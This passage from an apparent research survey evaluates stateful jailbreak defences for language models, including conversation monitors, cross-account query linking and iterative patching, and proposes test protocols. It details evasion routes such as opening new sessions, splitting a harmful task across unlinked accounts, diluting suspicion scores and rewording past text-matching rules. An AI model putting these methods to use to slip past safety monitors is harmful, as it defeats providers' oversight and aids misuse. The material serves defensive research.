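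The speed advantage is smaller once the time to compute the recurrent network's inputs is included. The network itself takes 0.2 milliseconds, but in an eight-turn conversation, computing its inputs takes 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard reads the whole transcript in 84 milliseconds. At 128 turns, computing the inputs takes 1.7 seconds per turn.

No attacker adapted to the monitor in any of these tests. Mishra and colleagues describe three ways to disguise an attack, including inserting harmless turns between harmful ones, but report no results for any of the three.

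### Checking the order of events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the risk score with written rules. It first converts each turn into a set of facts, using 52 text-matching rules and 6 more that link a request to earlier ones. There are 15 possible facts, such as "the user states a harmful objective", "the user asks to continue" and "the reply gives procedural detail". Ten specifications then define forbidden combinations of these facts, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns. All ten require the model to have given substantive help, so a harmful request that the model refuses never triggers an alarm by itself.

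The program compiles each specification into a small state machine. One of them forbids a harmful objective followed immediately by a request to continue that the model fulfils. It has three states:

- **Waiting.** If the user states a harmful objective, the machine moves to Pending.
- **Pending.** If the user now asks to continue and the reply helps without refusing, it moves to Violation. If the user states a harmful objective again, it stays in Pending. Otherwise it returns to Waiting.
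- **Violation.** The machine stays here for the rest of the conversation.

A single message about the weather after the harmful request returns this machine to Waiting. SpecGuard has separate facts recording that an earlier turn established a harmful objective, and other specifications can use these facts to cover longer gaps.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 recorded dialogues. The table compares SpecGuard with the guard model that best balanced detection and precision on each dataset.

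| Dataset | SpecGuard, detected | SpecGuard, false alarms | Best guard, detected | Best guard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The guard models judged each turn alone, so they had less information. Even so, memory of the previous turn explains little of the gap. With the single-turn specifications alone, SpecGuard still found most of the attacks. Adding the six two-turn specifications caught 25, 172 and 184 more attacks on the three datasets, or between 1% and 12% of all those detected, at a cost of only 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms. (The single-turn specifications may themselves use facts about earlier turns, so this could understate the value of memory.)

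In this design, every alarm lists the specification, the turns and the text that triggered it, so a reviewer can check it. The design needs only 14 milliseconds per turn on a laptop processor. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the state machines implement the specifications exactly, but the proof doesn't cover the step that extracts facts from the text. An attacker who finds wording that the text rules miss can get past all ten specifications even though the state machines are correct.

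The SpecGuard paper describes an adaptive attacker in its threat model, but its tests use only recorded dialogues. In the live version, SpecGuard holds each reply back while it checks for a violation. If it finds one, it withholds the reply and leaves the committed record as it was before that turn, so Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁. This could matter against an adaptive attacker, who remembers the blocked attempt even though the monitor's record omits it. R³ and Crescendo have to delete failed turns from the target's context to gain this advantage, but SpecGuard provides it. A deployer could avoid the problem by counting blocks separately.

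### Setting the alarm threshold

*SpecGuard* and *Stateful Guardrails* do not establish how many attacks a monitor will miss in use. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a guarantee about this, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Its monitor gives each turn a safety score and ends the conversation as soon as the score falls to a threshold λ.

To set λ, the developer collects n attack conversations and labels the first harmful reply in each. The developer then chooses the lowest λ that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of them before the user saw that reply, where γ is the desired success rate. With 60 conversations and γ = 90%, the defence must stop at least 55, since 61 × 0.9 = 54.9. The defence will then stop a new attack conversation in time with probability at least γ, as long as that conversation is exchangeable with the collected ones, which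 in practice means it must come from the same mix of attackers and methods.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score, but the number of harmless conversations the monitor ends depends on it. With 15 attack conversations and γ = 95%, the rule requires 15.2 successes out of 15, which no threshold can achieve, so the monitor meets its guarantee by refusing everybody. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 attack conversations to be useful, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

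Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem built their scores from existing classifiers and from the distance between the current turn and the most similar turns in a harmless collection. They tested three sets of attacks, with the target model either behaving normally or following instructions to comply. The table shows the attack success rate when the monitor ends 5% of harmless conversations.

| Attacks | Normal target, Conf-Guard | Normal target, best classifier | Compliant target, Conf-Guard | Compliant target, best classifier |
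|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 9.6% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 against GPT-5 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Human prompts from MHJ against Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.8% | 31.4% | 47.2% | 56.2% |

The human prompts were much harder to stop, even though they were replayed from a fixed list. On the automated attacks, Conf-Guard did slightly better or slightly worse than the best classifier.

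Most of these scores use only the current turn, so the monitor retains little beyond whether an earlier turn crossed the threshold. Including the conversation history didn't reliably help. It lowered the attack success rate against Llama Guard 3 from 40.7% to 37.2% on the human prompts with a normal target, but raised it from 22.6% to 60.6% on the Gemini attacks. A classifier trained mainly on short exchanges may perform poorly on long ones.

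The automated attackers wrote each message in response to the target's last reply, but they apparently didn't adapt to the monitor, which scored their conversations afterward. The guarantee covers an attacker who changes tactics within a conversation, provided that the calibration attackers did the same, but not one who studies the monitor and returns with a new method. When Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guaranteed rate held in most cases but not all.

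The guarantee also applies to one conversation at a time. If γ is 95% and each conversation independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who starts 20 of them has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Misleading the attacker

*CoopGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to damage the attacker's record as well as improve the defender's. It uses four language-model agents: one delays suspicious users with vague replies, one writes harmless decoys that look like progress, one analyses the log, and one coordinates the others. The agents' shared record includes earlier decoys so that later ones don't contradict them. An attacker who trusts a decoy adds a false lead to their own record.

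The delaying agent computes its suspicion from a decaying sum, which can be written as Rₜ = λRₜ₋₁ + f(xₜ), where f scores the current message and λ is a decay factor below 1. If λ were 0.5, three messages in a row that score zero would reduce the total to an eighth of its earlier value. An attacker could therefore lower this total by chatting about something else.

The test set, EMRA, has 5,200 attack queries of eight types, arranged in sequences that start with a direct harmful question and become more evasive. On the multi-turn measure, attack success rates with CoopGuard were 1.1% for GPT-5, 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% for DeepSeek-V3. With the best existing defence for each model, they were 3.0%, 2.8% and 6.8%. The paper's headline reduction of 78.9% therefore overstates CoopGuard's lead over the strongest alternatives.

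The multi-turn measure also seems to be an average of the success rates for direct, rephrased and jailbreak queries, because the numbers match that average in nearly every row. If so, it isn't the share of episodes with at least one success. For DeepSeek-V3, the three rates were 0%, 13.8% and 4.2%, which average 6.0%. If each episode contained one query of each kind, between 13.8% and 18.0% of episodes would include a success.

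The attacks come from a fixed set, so no attacker responded to the decoys, and the main idea behind CoopGuard remains untested. Li, Liu and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate or a time to detection. On a set of harmless dialogues, CoopGuard's answers scored about 0.8 points lower for completeness with all three models. False alarms could be harmful because a legitimate user can see a refusal but has no way of knowing that a decoy answer is useless.

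*Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is almost certainly a longer version of the April paper, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It describes the same four agents, the same three target models and a dataset with the same name and size, and its code is in a repository called CoopGuard. Its headline reduction in attack success is 69%, compared with 78.9% in the April paper, and its reported increase in the attacker's token use is 199%, compared with 168%.

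The August version usefully distinguishes attacks that build up a context from attacks that make repeated, separate attempts, and it targets the second kind. The multi-round attacker described at the start works this way, and loses nothing by leaving a conversation because the next attempt doesn't depend on it.

### What a new session erases

Each of these monitors starts a new conversation with an empty record M₀. Suppose the attacker opens a new session for every attempt. In round t the monitor then computes

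Mₜ = U(M₀, xₜ, yₜ),

which contains nothing from rounds 1 to t − 1. The attacker's record Aₜ₋₁ still contains all of them. The monitor has become a filter for single messages, whatever its design.

How much a defence loses in a one-turn session depends on its design. Six of SpecGuard's ten specifications can never match, because they need two consecutive turns. CRA has no drift or trend in refusals to measure, and CoopGuard's sum has only one term. Conf-Guard loses the least because it keeps the least information from earlier turns.

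The attacker doesn't have to reset every round. In the worked example, it could ask for the employer and job role in one session, and for the schedule and home address in another. The first session ends with a score of 0.16. In the second, the weight is 0.55 and the share of facts is one half, so S₂ is 0.20. If drift is the same as in turn 2 of the first session, the score is about 0.22. The attacker then has the full profile, and both scores are well below the warning level of 0.45.

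An attack that depends on context is harder to split across sessions, because starting a new session also removes the context the attack needs. But the M2S results suggest that the attacker can often put that context into the first message of the new session.

Ending a conversation after an alarm can make this worse. The attacker has to start a new conversation, and the evidence that justified the alarm is lost with the old one unless the service stores it elsewhere, such as on the account.

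### How to test a conversation monitor

None of the results above shows robustness to an attacker who adapts to the monitor. A test against such an attacker would probably give much worse results, given how the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested fared.

**Time to detection.** Let h be the turn of the first harmful reply and a the turn of the first alarm. If the application holds each reply until the monitor has scored it, the monitor prevents harm when a ≤ h. If the monitor runs after the reply goes out, the alarm must come on an earlier turn (a < h). The tester should report the distribution of h − a and the share of attacks stopped in time, counting missed attacks in the denominator. If a monitor misses the difficult attacks, averaging over only the detected ones can make it look fast. Li, Chen and colleagues avoid this by plotting the share of all attacks detected against progress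 through the dialogue. However, they measure progress as a fraction of the final length, which nobody knows until the conversation ends.

Evaluations should report the final attack success rate alongside these figures, because an early alarm helps little if the attacker still gets the answer later.

A test of these defences needs long, legitimate conversations on sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, a novelist planning a poisoning or a student analysing malware. The conversations must be long because false alarms accumulate over turns. A monitor with an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm on each turn will raise at least one in about 4% of eight-turn conversations and 18% of forty-turn ones.

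The attacks and the harmless conversations should also have similar lengths. Mishra and colleagues found that every gradual attack in one public dataset had three user turns and every comparison case had one, so counting turns alone gave a perfect AUROC. When they compared the same attacks with ordinary three-turn chats, their weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.083, far below chance, because ordinary users change the subject a lot, which the monitor scored as drift toward harm.

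Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless conversations. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations, or about 11 false alarms for every attack it catches.

**Learning from blocks.** After an alarm, the test should show the attacker whatever the product would show a user, such as a refusal, a notice or a closed chat, and then let it continue. In at least one arm of the test, the attacker should also know how the monitor works. It could then dilute the weighted sum's score with other names, or rephrase a request that SpecGuard blocked until the text rules no longer matched. As before, practice and scoring should use separate tasks.

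**New sessions.** As in the test for chat products, the attacker can open a new chat at any time, and k counts attempts across all its sessions. To find out what the monitor's memory contributes, the tester can run the same attacker in four arms:

| | Attacker must stay in one session | Attacker may open new sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor keeps its record within a session | Measures the benefit of memory at its best | Matches most chat products |
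| Monitor's record wiped after every turn | Baseline | Baseline with resets |

The model should keep the conversation in all four arms until the attacker opens a new session, so that only the monitor's memory changes between the rows. The tester must also set a separate threshold for each row, so that both versions of the monitor interrupt the same share of harmless conversations. Otherwise the version with memory might catch more attacks only because it raises more alarms. If memory lowers the attack success rate in the left column but not in the right, the monitor works only against attackers who stay in one conversation, and the service needs a record that lasts after a chat ends.

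## Testing defences that link sessions or are updated between rounds

A service can keep information from an attack by storing the queries and comparing new ones with them. It can also update the defence by adding a rule or retraining a filter. Researchers tried query comparison on image classifiers several years before anyone applied it to language models.

### The precedent in image classification

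An attacker can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it slightly. Without access to the classifier's internals, the attacker has to find the right alteration by trial and error, sending thousands of nearly identical versions. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) detect the attack by looking for these similar images. Their defence turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists, and stores the lists by account. It bans an account if the average distance between a new image and the 50 nearest ones in the account's record is too small. They set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger a ban.

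Two standard attacks still succeeded every time. One needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 detections, while the other needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, which is about as fast as this defence can react, since it needs 50 earlier images for the comparison. The attacker loses an account with each detection, so Chen and colleagues measure the defence by the number of accounts an attack uses up, though losing accounts hinders the attacker only if they are hard to get.

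*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removed the dependence on accounts by comparing each image with those of all users. It computes a fingerprint from one-way hashes, short codes that nobody can turn back into the image, and rejects a query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with that of an earlier query. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. Attackers who continued after being detected never succeeded against Blacklight, but succeeded 78 to 100% of the time against the account-based defence.

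Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then attacked four defences of this kind, including both of these, with methods designed for them (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). The best attacks raised the success rate from near zero to almost 100% on several datasets. Each rejection had given the attacker information about what the defence counted as similar. A test that hides rejections from the attacker, or doesn't let it use them, will therefore make such a defence look stronger than it is.

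Similarity between requests is also a weaker sign of an attack in text than in images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that harmless users sometimes send near-duplicate images, such as stills from a security camera. Chatbot users ask the same questions all the time, so a defence for language models has to judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

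### A monitor that reads across accounts

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built does this in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the new request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
3. The program compares this list with the average of each existing group of conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
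4. Each group keeps a record of its suspicious members, without duplicates.
5. If the new request looks suspicious, or the group's highest scores add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the request together with the group's most suspicious members. It then allows or refuses the request.

Later requests that join the group go through the same review, with more evidence available. Comparing a request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation, and about 99% of requests had almost no added delay.

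To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, splits a hacking task into ordinary-looking engineering jobs and gives each to a separate GPT-5.2 session. The weaker model solved none of the hard tasks alone and 37 to 40% of them with GPT-5.2's help. They then mixed the attacks into recorded benign traffic. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one harmful request.

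| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Linking added roughly ten points with a similar effect on benign users, and it caught attacks about 30% earlier. But both monitors miss more when attacks are rarer, and even in the lower rows, about one conversation in 100 is part of an attack. A large provider's traffic probably contains far fewer. One refusal also doesn't necessarily stop an attack, because the attacker may already have the other pieces from other sessions.

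Six red-teamers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then attacked successive versions of it for two months, sending more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs. Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak reuse variants of it after they switch accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response to weaknesses the red-teamers found, so the exercise doesn't give a success rate for the final version. They say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

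### The November 2026 test

Sabolić and colleagues adapted this monitor to a different threat, an attacker who refines one jailbreak over thousands of queries. The attacker can use any number of accounts but learns only whether the defence allowed or blocked each query. They ran PAIR, modified for this setting, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated search that needs only this feedback. They also ran a version of PAIR that sends opening attempts without learning from the results. An attack succeeds if the defence lets through a query containing the full harmful request, even if no model answers it. The success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those in earlier sections.

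| Attack | Queries allowed per request | Success, each query judged alone | Success, queries also grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |
| PAIR's opening attempts only | 4,800 | 60% | 11% |

Grouping stops attackers who don't learn almost as well as it stops those who do, because it responds to similar queries regardless of how they were produced. The test used only 35 harmful requests, so a true success rate of up to 10% could still produce a result of zero. The 9% for PAIR also depends on tuning. A better-configured PAIR reached about 26%, or 49% with ten times the queries. A better prompt for the defence's query classifier then reduced the 26% to zero on the 15 requests tested.

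The grouped defence blocked 3.5% of benign requests, compared with 0.35% when it judged each query alone. Out of a million benign requests, it would block 35,000 instead of 3,500. If one request in 10,000 came from an attacker, about 100 attack requests would accompany that million, and the defence would wrongly block at least 350 benign requests for each one. Sabolić and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they had removed borderline prompts from the benign traffic.

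These refusals would be concentrated on some users because, in this version, once the judge decides that a group is harmful, the defence rejects every later query that joins it. Someone whose work falls within such a group would be refused repeatedly, while most people would notice nothing. The defence also sends a group to the judge as soon as it has five different queries, however innocent they look, whereas Brown and colleagues require some suspicion first. Either difference may have contributed to the tenfold increase.

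The comparison also favors grouping in two ways. Grouping blocks 3.5% of benign traffic, more than the single-query classifier does, and a classifier strict enough to block the same share might have stopped more attacks. The experimenters measured attack success without any benign traffic, so the judge saw groups containing only attacks.

Attackers who adapted to the design succeeded again, on up to 100% of the requests.

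### Traffic that nobody can tie to an account

The pieces of a divided task may not resemble one another the way repeated jailbreak attempts do. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting a task into innocent questions worked better than the leading single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The split tasks often got past a monitor that looked across separate conversations.

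In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to recognize such pieces from their text alone, without account names, network addresses or session records. They trained a small model to place pieces of the same harmful project close together, even when their subjects differ, and to keep harmless requests away from them. A second, unmodified model measures literal similarity. When a request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the trained model places it very close to any earlier request.

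The first piece of a harmful project always gets through, because the defence has nothing earlier to match it with. In one test, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of 77% of harmful projects while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. The first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically already had one or two answers. Requiring three earlier matches instead of one lowered the share of harmful projects caught to 51%.

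TwinGate did better against a live attacker, whose success rate fell from 99% to 9%. Sun, Li and colleagues attribute this to TwinGate storing the attacker's failed attempts and using them to recognize later pieces. In most tests described so far, only the attacker learns from failures, but here the defender does too. Attackers who tried to evade TwinGate, including one with a copy of its weights, succeeded at most 18% of the time.

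A later paper with the same first author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is much less encouraging. It starts from a case in which three seemingly unconnected accounts each ask for a harmless piece of a harmful task, and the three pieces together complete it. The accounts could belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the answers outside the service. The service sees exactly the same requests either way, so any rule that relies on those requests must treat both cases alike. Better classifiers don't help, because the service never receives the information about who controls the accounts.

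A defence can still work against an attacker who gets one try with a fixed plan if ordinary users who make similar requests have recognizable histories, because the attacker's new accounts stand out. Retries remove this advantage. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any fixed low limit on wrongful blocking, the attacker's probability of success approaches 1 as the number of retries grows.

Their experiments use 91 tasks and 11,393 benign requests for the same functionality that the attacks need. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Each of the ten defences either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen, attacks succeeded on the first try at least 99% of the time. In another comparison, an attacker that adapted based on which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time,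 compared with 47.2% for one with a fixed plan.

The matched benign requests probably explain much of the contrast with TwinGate's results, because a piece of an attack is much easier to tell from ordinary traffic than from a harmless user's request for the same thing. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reaches a similar conclusion about attackers who copy a model. It calls monitoring "a filter, not a wall" because a provider can spot such a campaign only if its accounts look more coordinated than any set of ordinary customers does in the same week.

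### Scoring whole sessions

A service that can recognize a returning user has a cheaper option, which is to count how often its filters flag that user. Pfister and colleagues suggest two scores for such a defence. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attack sessions that end without a success, or one minus the attack success rate for whole sessions. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer then chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the defence with the highest value of

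(1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR.

Suppose defence A has an AFR of 90% and an SCR of 80%, while defence B has 70% and 99%. With equal weights, their combined scores are nearly the same, at 0.850 for A and 0.845 for B. If the developer sets λ, the weight on SCR, to 0.8, B scores 0.932 and A scores 0.820. Publishing the two rates separately lets readers apply their own weights.

Pfister and colleagues used recorded Gandalf sessions to test a rule that ends a session after a set number of flags. Among sessions in which an attack got past all the filters, a limit of three flags on the combined defence would have ended 75% before that attack.

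Ending a session after three flags works because attackers usually collect more flags than other people. If a filter has a 2% chance of flagging each message from an ordinary user, independently of the others, a ten-message session has an 18% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.09% chance of three or more. An attacker whose messages are flagged half the time would reach three flags in 95% of such sessions. But a nurse whose questions are flagged 20% of the time would have about a third of her sessions ended.

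The 75% is probably too high for an attacker who knows about the rule, because the Gandalf players had no reason to avoid flags. The harm to users is also uncertain, because Pfister and colleagues had no long sessions from real users. They assembled artificial ones instead, using 60 prompts deliberately written to fall near the filters' limits. They also point out that SCR misses some of the harm, such as the shorter answers the model gave under strict instructions even when it refused nothing.

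### The costs of a shared memory

**Linking identities.** To link accounts, a provider can require a phone number or payment card, or look for accounts with the same network address and similar timing. These methods can miss one person's accounts if they share nothing visible, and can wrongly link a thousand students who share a university's network. If the defence treats unrelated people as one, their separate harmless requests can look like parts of one harmful project. Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs evidence or controls beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. Identity checks take away the privacy of people with good reasons to want it, and may exclude those without the right documents.

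Blacklight erases its record of past queries every day or two. This is safe against attacks that need thousands of queries, and its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years. The same policy would be weak against a task split into three questions, since the attacker could ask one every few days.

TwinGate's figures allow a rough estimate of the hardware a longer memory would need. One graphics processor with 40 GB of memory holds six million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second, one of the loads tested. By merging similar old records, TwinGate kept most of its accuracy while storing a quarter of the requests. Even with that reduction, a month's traffic at the same rate would require about 650 million records, or 108 such processors for each of its two databases. Slower storage would be cheaper but would add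 delay.

**Privacy.** Blacklight can work from hashes, but a model that judges a group of conversations needs some information about what people wrote. Sabolić and colleagues built a second defence, modelled on Clio, whose judge reads only short summaries. It stopped unmodified BPJ completely, so the judge didn't need the original text, at least for that attack. However, a model still has to read every request to write the summaries, and the provider has to decide how long to keep them.

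**Wrongful blocking.** A defence that links users can refuse one person because of what strangers asked. Appeals are difficult because the provider can't explain the refusal properly without revealing other people's requests. The provider can limit the damage by letting suspicion expire. In the red-team exercise by Brown and colleagues, ambiguous examples that stayed in a group's record too long caused many false alarms. The provider can also respond to a suspicious group by examining the next request more closely, as their monitor does, instead of refusing everything that resembles the group.

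Attackers may also want to cause wrongful blocks, because operators will turn off a defence that annoys enough customers. In the November test, an attacker who sent 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic, added 5.2 percentage points to the share of benign requests blocked. TwinGate's wrongful-block rate stayed near 0.2% under a different attack with the same aim.

### How to test a defence that links sessions

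The tester has to decide when to erase the defence's record. If it survives from one episode to the next, the first attack may get a group blocked and spoil every later attack on the same subject. The episodes are then no longer independent, and the result depends on their order. The tester can avoid this by starting each episode with a fresh copy of the same record, already filled with benign traffic. A second series that carries the record over would show how much the service gains from having seen earlier attackers, provided the tester randomizes and reports the order of the episodes.

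The tester should run the attacker with one account, with several, and with no limit on accounts, and k should count queries across all of them. As in a test of a conversation monitor, the attacker should see what a customer would see after a block, and in one arm it should know how the defence works. The tester can then match thresholds on benign traffic, as before, and compare three defences: one that judges each request alone, one that keeps a history for each account, and one that links accounts.

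Testers should put attacks and benign requests through the defence in the same run, at several ratios. Some of the benign requests should come from people with legitimate reasons to ask for the same things as the attacker. Testers should report wrongful blocks per million requests and the share of users wrongly blocked more than once, both during attacks and in quiet periods. When an attacker splits a task into pieces, testers should also report how many pieces the attacker received before the first block.

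### Defences that change between rounds

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a red-team agent to attack a system and a blue-team agent to study the attack and repair the system before the next round. Both agents start each round without memory of the last one. Only the repaired system carries over, so only the defending side keeps a record.

In one experiment, the blue team wrote rules for a filter that screens jailbreaks. Over four rounds, the share of attacks blocked rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns a successful attack took rose from 1.5 to 11.1. Later filters were also better at blocking attacks from earlier rounds, and wrongful blocks stayed rare. But more than half of the attacks still succeeded at the end, and an attacker who remembered earlier rounds might have done better.

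Huang and colleagues also ran the first and last filters on jailbreak collections that neither team had used. On JailbreakBench, the share blocked rose from 96% to 99%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The original filter already blocked nearly everything in JailbreakBench but nothing from the live attacker, so the benchmark could hardly have measured the improvement.

Huang and colleagues' other experiment involved repairing ten known vulnerabilities in a web application for pharmacies. After five rounds, 90% of the attacks failed and the application still worked. For comparison, they also tested agents that cooperated instead of competing. In up to 60% of cases, those agents stopped the attack by breaking the application. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have scored these cases as successes.

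ACEA, the arena described at the start, lets the attacker rather than the defender keep its memory, for thirty rounds against each defender. Because the experimenters erase that memory before the next pairing, the results can't show how a defender performs against an attacker with experience of similar systems. A tester could add an arm in which the attacker's memory carries over between defenders, who are faced in random order. Neither design covers the usual situation on a commercial service, where attackers keep their notes and the provider continues to update its filters.

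A provider can quickly patch a filter after observing only a few attacks. It has a model write many variants of each attack, trains the filter on these variants and harmless requests, and deploys the updated filter. This doesn't require retraining the main model. However, the filter may learn the wording of those few examples or start blocking requests about the same subject.

### Testing an updated defence

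The tester should fix the test material before the first update and keep it from whoever, or whatever, writes the patches. Each part answers a different question:

| Test material | Question |
|---|---|
| The attacks that prompted the update | Does the patch work at all? |
| New variants of the same method | Did the filter learn more than the wording? |
| Methods held back from the developer | Does the improvement carry over to other attacks? |
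| Attacks from earlier rounds | Has the update reopened an old hole? |
| Benign tasks, including some close to the attacks | Does the product still do its job? |
| A live attacker with a new budget | How long does the patch last? |

The held-back attacks should differ from the rest in method, not only in wording. If the tester splits the prompts at random, variants of the same attack end up on both sides of the split, and a defence that has memorized them appears to generalize. TwinGate's developers held out all the attacks written by one model and saw only a slight drop in detection. That is a weaker check than testing on unseen kinds of task, where Sun, Zhao and colleagues' attacks nearly always succeeded.

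For benign tasks, the tester should check the result as well as whether the model refused, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested whether the application still ran. It also helps to make the old filter stricter until it blocks the same share of benign requests as the patched one, and then compare how many attacks each stops. If the numbers are the same, the patch achieved no more than lowering the old filter's threshold would have.

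A held-out set loses its value once the developer has seen the results and written another patch in response. Testing a long series of updates therefore requires either new attacks for each round or a final set that nobody opens until the end.

### Update speed

Turn-based tests such as RvB pause the attacker while the defender makes repairs. Real attackers keep going, so the outcome depends on how long a patch takes compared with the time needed to find a new attack. Suppose an attacker needs a hours to find a method that works and can use it for d hours before the provider notices and patches it. If the attacker then starts again, it has a working method for a fraction

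d / (a + d)

of the time. Take a to be five hours, slightly more than the red-teamers described earlier would need to send 400 requests. If a patch takes a day, the attacker has a working method 83% of the time. A one-hour patch cuts this to 17%. If patches still take a day but make the next attack seven times as hard to find, roughly the increase in turns that Huang and colleagues measured, the figure is 41%.

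This model leaves out attackers who collect several methods in advance and use them one at a time. Against them, a fast patch helps only if it also blocks the methods still in reserve, so the held-back attacks in the table matter even more. The model also assumes the provider notices the attack. If the attacker uses a method rarely and quietly, d may be months.

How quickly the defender patches barely affects an ASR that counts only the first success, because the patch comes afterward. To measure the benefit of faster patching, the tester can let the attacker and defender work at the same time and count the harmful answers the attacker collects over a fixed period, such as a week. The tester should report what triggers an update, how long each update takes from the first successful attack to release, and how many queries the attacker sends in between. Repeating the test with hourly updates,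 daily updates and no updates would show how much of the protection comes from speed. Each run should start with the same filter and use an attacker that keeps its full history throughout.
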